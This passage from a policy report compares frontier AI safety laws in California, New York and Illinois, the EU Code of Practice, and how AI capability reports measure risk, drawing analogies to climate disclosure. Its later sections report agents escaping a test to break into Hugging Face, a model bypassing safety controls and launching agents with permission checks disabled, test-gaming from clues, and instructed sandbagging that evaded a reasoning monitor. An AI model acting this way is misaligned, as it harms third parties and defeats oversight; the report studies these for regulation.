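A company whose framework says "we will not release this model without the filter" takes a legal risk in all three states, or soon will. Writing "we will apply safeguards as appropriate" carries almost no risk, so lawyers reviewing the next version have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording. If enough companies follow that advice, the laws that made frameworks compulsory will also have made them worse, because their commitments will be vaguer.

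Climate reporting offers little guidance here, because climate disclosure laws do not penalize a company for missing its own targets and so do not give it a similar reason to make them vague.

Defenders of the laws can reply that a company cannot stop disclosing altogether. It has to address all ten topics and summarize its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a model. If it weakens a promise, it has to publish a justification that journalists, customers and rivals can read. The ban on false statements also covers anything the company says about catastrophic risk, even if its framework promises little.

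California's law might accept a framework that contains only this about thresholds: "We define capability thresholds with our internal experts and assess them using a range of evaluations." The law requires the developer to describe how it approaches the matter, and this sentence arguably does so. The Attorney General could argue that it is too thin to comply, but no regulation defines what is enough, and SB 53 gives no agency the power to write one. The sentence would be less likely to comply in New York, where the description has to be "in detail" and the new office can issue rules. It would clearly have failed the first version of the RAISE Act, because no reader could use it to determine whether the developer had done what it promised. New York's lawmakers later removed the requirement that would have directly addressed this vagueness.

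The minimum content requirements stop a company from ignoring a topic, but in California they probably do not stop it from being vague about one. The duty to justify changes protects existing promises better, because a company has to justify publicly any decision to replace a firm rule with a loose one. But that duty does not prevent a company from adopting the loose rule in its first framework.

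The evidence so far is inconclusive. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge soon after SB 53 took effect, which fits the objection, but the main reasons it gave were scientific uncertainty, politics and competition. It had already loosened several rules in 2024, when breaking them carried no state penalty. xAI's framework also used the phrase "may utilize" before SB 53 took effect. And Anthropic's 2026 policy defines exactly what counts as a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which a company mainly concerned with avoiding lawsuits would be unlikely to do. Companies evidently have reasons besides legal risk to be vague, and some reasons to be precise.

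A developer could also avoid the penalty without vague wording, by putting only its safest commitments in the legal framework and publishing more ambitious goals in a separate document that it is not bound to follow. That might be tolerable if readers could tell the two apart, since even a modest promise has some value if a court can enforce it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the right level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years, so it was still unsettled more than ten months after the act took effect.

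### The complaint about different state rules

Companies would rather deal with one national rule. Mondaq's account of the final RAISE Act describes it as "another unique state standard", in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state laws with federal legislation. From January 2027, a developer will face different deadlines, forms and fees in three states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that the obligations overlap but are not uniform.

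For now, the differences between the three laws look manageable. Hochul described the RAISE Act as creating "a unified benchmark" with California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws. One sufficiently detailed framework could satisfy all of them, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three standard deadlines. The remaining burden is mostly duplicate filing, and it falls on companies that each have more than $500 million in revenue. The differences are also smaller than changes that adopters have made to the ISSB standards, such as China's addition of double materiality.

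The complaint may become stronger with time, because New York can add reporting duties by regulation, and if Illinois or California amends its law in a different direction, one document may no longer be enough. None of the three states accepts a report filed with another state in place of its own. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents. Illinois can accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes published safety frameworks as an area of emerging consensus and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

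Pritzker presented the state laws as a response to inaction in Washington. Before signing SB 315, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. A federal law could remove the duplication, but companies' support would depend on what it required. Some may want a national rule mainly because they expect it to be weaker than the state laws.

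### The case for "trust but verify"

The best argument for letting companies write their own rules is that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because governments that act too early may lock in policies that do not work, while waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design safeguards and publish their reasons, while public bodies check their claims.

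This is a reasonable way to handle how quickly the field changes, and it explains why the framework, the transparency report and the incident report belong in one law. In the example of the missing filter, the framework shows what the company promised, and the transparency report shows what it claims to have done. A whistleblower or an incident may reveal what it actually did.

Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Their new jobs give them useful knowledge of how the act works, but also a reason to think well of it. The report does not present the act as sufficient, and says California needs stronger means of evaluating models and a response to AI that can automate AI research.

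So far, the three states rely more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. All three require companies to disclose a good deal, but California relies largely on the companies' own summaries, and its Office of Emergency Services has no clear power under the act to demand the test results behind them. New York has gone a little further. The Paypers reports that the state set up a research center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced models independently and help the state review the frameworks. The center began with $55 million in donations and capital.

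The evidence these laws are supposed to produce will arrive slowly. California's annual incident reports are due to begin on 1 January 2027, and New York's a year later. Illinois has until January 2029 to publish its first.

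## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The three American states rely largely on companies' own summaries of their safety work. The European Union expects developers to disclose much more of the underlying evidence, but mainly to a regulator, in confidence. Its Code of Practice sets out what the regulator should receive and how a company should decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

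### How a voluntary code fits into a binding law

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on the providers of models with "systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore cause harm on a large scale. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach the EU threshold in less than 12 days, compared with 116 days for the one in SB 53.

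Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect their models and hardware from attack. The article states these duties in a few lines. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain in detail how to meet them.

A provider can rely on a code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires a provider that follows neither to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A provider that refuses to sign the code therefore still has all four duties.

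Signing the code does not guarantee compliance either. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under Article 55, regulators presume that a company complies only if it follows a harmonised standard, although CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that signatories benefit from this presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in another way.

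### Who wrote the code

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the third is specific to models with systemic risk. The chairs for that chapter were Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio. Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, later worked on the Carnegie report about SB 53.

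AI companies commented on the drafts alongside academics and campaign groups, but they did not control the text. They had less power over it than companies had over the TCFD recommendations, which an industry task force wrote, and far less than AI companies have over their own safety frameworks. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants, while Deloitte reports more than 1,400. The code came out on 10 July 2025, two months late, which Deloitte attributes to disagreements among participants.

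The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) released in March, contained 16 commitments on systemic risk. The final version has ten, but some of that reduction may come from merging commitments, so the count alone doesn't show that the code became weaker. The third draft also had no key performance indicators, which measure how well a company keeps a commitment. The chairs sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Without such indicators, readers of the reports have no common figures for comparing companies.

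In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs said they wrote the chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test. Because the chapter was designed for the largest developers, it could be a heavy burden for a company whose model is far from the most advanced.

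### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

Each signatory writes a framework, as developers do under SB 53, but the code prescribes more of the reasoning in it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides that reasoning into identifying risks, analyzing them and deciding whether they are acceptable.

Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes, and describe how each could come about.

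The company then analyzes each risk. It studies evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents, and runs tests that are at least state of the art. It also estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either a number or a word such as "moderate".

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company divides it into tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached. The company also has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may understate the model's abilities and its safeguards may fail.

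Suppose a company's framework says that a model reaches the second biological tier if novices using it can correctly plan 50 per cent of a set of laboratory tasks. Novices using its new model correctly plan 44 per cent. The company has set a margin of 10 percentage points, so it treats any score above 40 per cent as reaching the tier. It has to add the safeguards its framework lists for that tier, perhaps a filter and tighter security, and then assess the risk again. If novices manage only 15 per cent with the filter on, even when they try to get around it, the company may conclude that the risk is acceptable.

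If the risk is still unacceptable, a signatory may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. Depending on the case, it must hold the model back, restrict access to it or recall it. This is a version of the strongest promise in the voluntary frameworks, a promise that SB 53 left out.

Anthropic signed the code and later dropped its own pledge to pause. The two decisions may be compatible, because the code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code's rules on accepting risk do not address whether a company can call a risk acceptable because competitors already create most of it. Anthropic's 2026 policy allows that argument under certain conditions, and the Commission may eventually have to decide whether to accept it.

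Even so, the code leaves signatories less room to be vague than California's law does. A framework that said only that the company's experts define the thresholds might satisfy the law, but not the code, which requires measurable tiers and a justification for them. The code also requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that passes the next tier, so that safeguards can be ready in time.

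### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A signatory must give the office its full framework within five business days of approving it, and a model report by the time it releases a model. The signatory can redact the model report only where national security law requires it. If the signatory is acting in good faith, the office can let it send a short interim report first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

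In the report, the company explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It also provides all the test results relevant to the risks, describes how it ran the tests, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The office can ask for more samples. Reading them would let its staff see, for example, whether a model failed a biology test because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer.

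The company must also describe how safeguards differ between versions of a model, so the developer in the earlier example would have to tell the AI Office that the direct access it sold to businesses lacked the filter.

The Code provides for outside evaluation both before and after release. The company has to attach any available reports from outside evaluators to its model report or, if it used no outside evaluators, explain why it qualified for an exception. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. It generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

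A signatory must report serious incidents within these times after learning that its model was, or probably was, involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

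The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, perhaps because an attack can keep spreading while the company investigates. The biggest difference from SB 53 is that a developer would have to report stolen weights to the AI Office within five days even if nobody had been hurt.

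### What the code took from companies and what it added

Much of this would have been familiar to the companies. The table compares the code with METR's December 2025 count of elements in twelve company frameworks.

| Subject | Companies' own frameworks | The code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 have them | Measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, with reasons |
| Halting | 9 have conditions for halting release, 8 for halting development | No going ahead unless the company finds the risk acceptable |
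| Security for model weights | 11 of 12 cover it | Protection against insiders and a team of about ten professional hackers with up to €1 million |
| Outside evaluation | Companies choose when and how | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Forecasts of the next threshold | Not counted | Required, with the assumptions behind them |
| Reports to a regulator | Not counted | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |

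The code's most useful addition may be the duty to give reasons. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the most established company frameworks with international risk management standards. It found that the frameworks often did not explain why a company had chosen a threshold, or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. The code asks companies to explain both. Ziosi helped write the code, so the close match is unsurprising, but anyone trying to judge a framework from outside would notice the same gaps.

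The code has since influenced safety frameworks in turn. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample for developers to adapt, draws mainly on the code and secondarily on METR's own list of what companies' frameworks had in common. The code is therefore becoming the shared template that AI developers lacked when they wrote their first frameworks.

### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has little practical effect on them. The signatories' joint task force, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to make sure they apply the code consistently.

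xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright. A company that objected mainly to safety regulation would have done the reverse.

Meta is the most prominent American developer missing from the list. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The code does go into more detail than the Act, whose Article 55 does not mention forecasts of future capabilities or random samples of test outputs. But a few lines of law cannot define an adequate evaluation, so someone has to supply the detail. The lack of a framework does not explain Meta's refusal to sign, because Meta was one of the six companies that had all nine of METR's elements.

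DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, have also not signed the code. The act applies to any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market, but the Commission would have to assess each company's own way of complying.

### Writing for a regulator

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. SB 53 requires publication by default, with redactions as exceptions. The climate laws depend on publication even more heavily, because they rely on investors reacting to what companies report.

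In a confidential report, a company can explain exactly how testers got around its biological weapons filter without teaching others to do it, and it has less reason to worry about what competitors might learn. But independent researchers cannot check whether the company's reasoning is sound or whether the regulator has read it carefully. California's SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework.

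Much then depends on the AI Office's staff. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The code's chairs had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the whole act.

For sustainability reporting under the CSRD, the EU also left the drafting to outside experts, at EFRAG, but the Commission then adopted the resulting standards, the ESRS, as law. So the tannery in the earlier example could not propose its own way of reporting pollution. The ESRS also specify individual figures to report, while the AI code mostly sets out a process and leaves companies to choose the measurements.

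That makes sense for a field in which tests quickly go out of date. The code repeatedly requires "state of the art" methods, so its demands rise as researchers develop better tests, without redrafting. But a company and the AI Office may disagree about what the state of the art is. Both systems also let the company make a central judgement. The tannery decides whether its chromium is material, and the AI developer decides whether the risk from its model is acceptable. For AI, however, the regulator can test the product directly.

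### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

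The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is probably too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

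One set of questions concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring of released models. According to Mondaq, another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

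The requests followed a series of security incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as reported in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

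Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that the act begins to apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. No court has yet ruled on this reading.

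The code is clearer on this point than the act. Signatories agree to manage risks during development as well as after release, and to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so they may have promised more than the act requires. These extra commitments help the Commission get information, but they would be a weak basis for a fine, because the penalties are for breaking the act.

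On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

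## What the reports measure and whether they can be compared

Companies all report their emissions in tonnes, so an official can compare their reports directly. AI developers have no common unit, which makes it much harder for the Commission or anyone else to rank their models by risk.

### How a company turns its activity into tonnes

Under the GHG Protocol, a company usually estimates its emissions by multiplying the amount of each activity, called activity data, by an emission factor, which is the emissions per unit of that activity. In an example from BSI, the British standards body, the activity data for gas heating are the therms on the company's utility bills. Burning a therm of natural gas releases about 5.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a company that burns 10,000 therms reports about 53 tonnes.

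To add other greenhouse gases to the total, the company multiplies the weight of each by its global warming potential, which is the warming it causes compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide. Methane's is about 28 over a century, so a leak of 10 tonnes counts as 280 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Over 20 years it would be about 80, because methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down quickly. Using a century is a convention that some scientists dispute, but companies can still compare their totals because they all use it.

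The same formula gives a company's Scope 2 emissions. If the company buys 100 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in a year, and generating each kilowatt-hour emits 0.35 kilograms, its emissions are 35 million kilograms, or 35,000 tonnes.

Even this calculation can have two answers. Suppose the company has contracts with a wind farm for 60 million of those kilowatt-hours. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, so the answer is still 35,000 tonnes. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy. The wind power then counts as zero, and the other 40 million kilowatt-hours, at the same 0.35, come to 14,000 tonnes. The GHG Protocol requires companies to report both figures, as Altiorem's *GHG protocol scope 2 guidance* explains, so readers can compare two companies by the same method even if the companies advertise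 different figures.

The formula for Scope 3 is similar, but companies often lack the data it needs. The GHG Protocol's *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* includes a supplier-specific method. A supermarket using it would multiply the milk it buys from each farm by that farm's emissions per kilogram. This works only if the farm has measured its emissions reliably. Otherwise the supermarket can use the industry's average emissions per kilogram of milk, or even per dollar spent.

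Averages can hide real changes in emissions and show changes that didn't happen. If the supermarket uses an average per kilogram, its reported total stays the same when a farm halves its emissions. If it uses an average per dollar, a 10 per cent rise in the price of milk raises its reported emissions from milk by 10 per cent, even if the cows emit no more.

### Two developers' thresholds for biological weapons

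AI developers also publish many numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains dozens of test scores, but its main conclusions are in words. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry, but had not reached High in AI self-improvement. These judgements determine which safeguards the model needs, and no formula derives them from the scores.

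Help with biological weapons is a useful risk to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed results on it two days apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's followed on 3 September.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | High: gives a novice meaningful help to create a known severe threat | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it |
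| Main tests | Four sets of questions on laboratory work | Two long virology tasks, a set of virology questions, and a test of evading DNA screening |
| Judgement | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| Upper threshold | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | CB-2: replaces one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon |
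| Main tests | Four prediction tasks using biological data | Expert ratings, a planning exercise for biologists, and two modelling tasks using biological data |
| Judgement | Not reached | Not reached |

The two companies reached the same judgements, but they define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's lower threshold is about novices, while Anthropic's is about people who may have a science degree. A model that could help a biology graduate but not a complete beginner would reach Anthropic's CB-1 but might not reach OpenAI's High. Anthropic's definition also includes using the weapon, whereas OpenAI's covers only creating the threat. Neither company gives a number for how much help is "meaningful" or "significant".

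Even OpenAI's four tests for the Critical level use different units. One score is a rank correlation, another measures how much variation the model explains, a third is a composite, and the fourth is an error score, where lower is better. OpenAI calls the pass marks preliminary, and it consulted 14 outside experts and its own staff on three of them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses another scheme, which groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. In April 2026 Google added a "tracked" level below its critical ones. It also sets alert thresholds to warn staff before a model reaches a critical level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a model that crossed the alert threshold for a cyber level but not the level itself. If Google decides that a model is still far from the critical level, it may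 change the alert threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

The Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of AI capabilities, points out that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and does the assessing itself. It adds that nobody outside the company can say whether the level corresponds to another developer's.

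Some developers have published much less than others. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, Anthropic had reported more than ten tests in biology and chemistry for its leading model, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported none. Coverage has probably improved since then. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but xAI assesses them under its own framework.

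### Different scores on the same test

OpenAI and Anthropic share one test of virology knowledge, which is the closest their two reports come to a common measure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, developed the test. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists several statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and no false ones.

The companies use different pass marks. Anthropic treats a score of 22.1 per cent as notable, which was the average for the 36 human experts who took the test. OpenAI uses 31 per cent, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. A model that scored 27 per cent would pass Anthropic's mark but fall short of OpenAI's. Both companies' models now score so far above these marks that the difference no longer matters.

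Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent. Whether Astra did better depends on what one does with the questions it refused to answer:

- If refusals count as wrong answers, Astra scored 55.8 per cent.
- If they count as right answers, which OpenAI does to get a cautious upper estimate, it scored 63.1 per cent.
- The gap implies that Astra refused about 7.3 per cent of the questions. Leaving those out gives 55.8 ÷ 92.7, or about 60 per cent.

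SecureBio also left refusals out when it tested a pre-release version of Astra, which scored 57.8 per cent. Anthropic took several of its scores on this group of tests from an earlier version of its model that lacked the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

On another test, whether Astra passes depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI gave it 60 questions about practical knowledge that people normally pick up in a laboratory, with a pass mark of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, equivalent to 38 correct answers. Its score rises to 90 per cent if refusals and incomplete safe answers are counted as correct.

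Small changes to a test can also reverse a ranking. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, the score for its model Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 per cent, while the score for Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. If that is right, the gap of a few points between Astra and Mythos 5.1 probably isn't meaningful either.

Anthropic relies heavily on people's opinions for its upper threshold. It asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

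An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but criticizes Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts. It also estimates that in one modelling task, human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

### When a model recognizes a test

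A model may also find clues that its testers did not mean to give it. In one biology test, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software setting, which included "single_true", that only one would bind. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason.

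Models can also score well from memory. In one cybersecurity task, Astra failed to exploit the software flaw OpenAI gave it. It then recalled a different known flaw and used that to take control of the program.

More seriously, a model could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI then told Astra to avoid detection as well, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

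Astra was instructed to sandbag, so the experiment does not show that it would do so on its own. However, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect sandbagging if the model attempted it. This problem does not arise when a company measures its electricity use with a meter.

### Narrative reports and countable facts

AI safety reports therefore resemble the climate risk reports under SB 261 more than the emissions figures under SB 253. An AI developer chooses its thresholds and tests, much as the power company chose a carbon price for its gas plant. The developer then reasons about what someone might do with its model. Another company could make different choices and reach a different conclusion from similar facts.

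A report about rare disasters can express risk as a number. Ziosi and colleagues note that aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. They found that AI companies' thresholds are mostly qualitative, and that it is unclear whether levels for different dangers represent the same amount of risk. Aviation engineers can estimate failure rates from a long record of flights, but AI developers have no comparable record of weapons made with a model's help.

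Money might provide a common unit for some risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in a major cyberattack and how much AI could lower that cost. Two developers who studied the same attacks could compare these savings in dollars, although the results would still depend on expert estimates.

A few parts of an AI report can already be counted. The simplest is training compute, but it is a poor measure of danger because two models trained with the same amount of compute can have different abilities and safeguards.

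Incidents are more informative, especially when reported as a rate. Anthropic reports that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model outputs it monitored internally, Mythos 5.1 got around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks disabled. But each company decides what to flag, and one that looks harder will find more. Suppose one developer monitors all its internal use and finds 12 incidents, while another monitors a tenth and finds 3. The second appears safer, but if the rest of its use is similar, it had about 30. To compare incident counts, readers therefore need a common definition of an incident and a statement of how much use each developer monitored.

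Response times may be the easiest to compare. A developer could report the hours between discovering an incident and telling the authorities, or between learning of a jailbreak and blocking it. Developers would need a shared rule for when to start counting, since California's rule differs from the one in New York and Illinois. These figures would show how well a company handles problems, but not how dangerous its models are.

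### Candidates for a common standard

The GHG Protocol published its first corporate standard in 2001, 16 years before the TCFD's recommendations. The TCFD, and later the ISSB, could therefore ask for emissions in a unit that companies already used. AI developers and governments have no equivalent unit yet, but they are already trying to agree on a reporting template.

The nearest equivalent to the TCFD template is the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The framework opened in February 2025, and 20 organizations in seven countries reported in the first year, according to *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, an opinion post on the OECD's AI website. Their reports all cover the same subjects, including how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents.

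The disclosures are comparable, as the post says, but only in a limited sense. A reader can find the section on testing in each report but, without common tests or thresholds, cannot tell whose model is more dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is probably best placed to agree on measures because its members run many of the tests. It has published technical reports on safety frameworks, which Google lists among the sources for its own framework. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still use their own thresholds, so the forum has so far done more to help them use the same terms than the same scale.

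The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Both documents help organizations set up their risk management but do not define how much risk is acceptable.

The framework may still have some legal force. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that American courts could use it when deciding whether a developer was negligent. They cite a 1932 case in which the court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. A developer that ignored NIST's advice might likewise be unable to defend itself by showing that its competitors ignored it too. This could push companies towards a common process, but it would not make their test results comparable.

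Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write, could carry more legal weight. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice still serves in their place.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already has a general standard for risk management, ISO 31000, and a version for AI, ISO/IEC 23894. Ziosi and colleagues compared company frameworks with both and found the standards too abstract for advanced AI and too slow to change. ISO reviews its standards every five years, far less often than Anthropic has revised its safety policy.

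### Whether to standardize now

The main argument for acting soon is that researchers cannot easily make old reports comparable later. If each developer keeps changing its own tests, nobody will be able to say in 2030 how the risk from its models has changed since 2026. AI developers can also choose the tests and scoring methods that suit them, much as companies once chose among hundreds of climate reporting schemes.

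But many of today's tests would not work well as a lasting standard. OpenAI is retiring two of its biology tests and may retire two more because models are approaching the limit of what they can measure. Anthropic plans to drop its test of DNA screening because a design can pass even if it is unlikely to work in biology. If a 2025 law had made these tests mandatory, companies would still have to publish the scores, though readers would learn little from them. Companies could also train their models to get the results they wanted on tests they knew about in advance.

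The GHG Protocol offers a way around this problem, because companies keep the same formula while the emission factors change. An AI standard could similarly set fixed rules for how developers report test results and let an expert body replace the tests. Developers would have to state how they counted refusals, which safeguards were on, how much computing power they gave the model, and which people they compared it with. They could run old and new tests side by side for a year so that results remain comparable over time.

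OpenAI publishes its scores both with and without the adjustment for refusals, much as companies report two Scope 2 figures. If Anthropic did too, readers could compare Astra and Mythos 5.1 on the same basis. They would still not know how likely either model is to contribute to an attack, because none of these tests measures that.

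## Who checks the reports

Even when two companies' reports cannot be compared, each can be checked for accuracy. In climate reporting, an outside accountant or engineer reviews the report and gives an opinion on it. AI developers have only recently begun to let outsiders check their safety work in depth, and no American state will require an outside audit until 2028.

### How a verifier checks an emissions figure

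Suppose the supermarket chain from the earlier examples reports 27,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from its lorries. The lorries burned 10 million litres of diesel, and each litre releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The verifier receives the calculation, a list of the depots it covers, the emission factor and the fuel records. The verifier then decides how large an error must be to matter to a reader. A common threshold is 5 per cent of the reported total, which here is 1,350 tonnes.

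For limited assurance, the verifier might compare the fuel total with the distance the lorries drove. If distance rose by 15 per cent and fuel by only 2 per cent, it would ask why, and might learn that a new depot had not sent in its records. But if a depot's records were missing in both years, the two years would look consistent and the verifier might never notice.

For reasonable assurance, the verifier also tests the records. It compares a sample of invoices with the fuel suppliers' own statements, visits some depots, and checks the list of depots against the rent the company pays. If the sampled invoices show 3 per cent more fuel than the company recorded, and the rest are similar, the company has left out 300,000 litres, or about 810 tonnes. That is less than 1,350 tonnes, so the verifier could still sign, although it would normally ask for a correction first.

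The signed statement is usually short. It identifies the figures, the accounting rules and the level of assurance, and gives the verifier's conclusion. The invoices and working papers stay private. The verifier does not judge whether 27,000 tonnes is too much.
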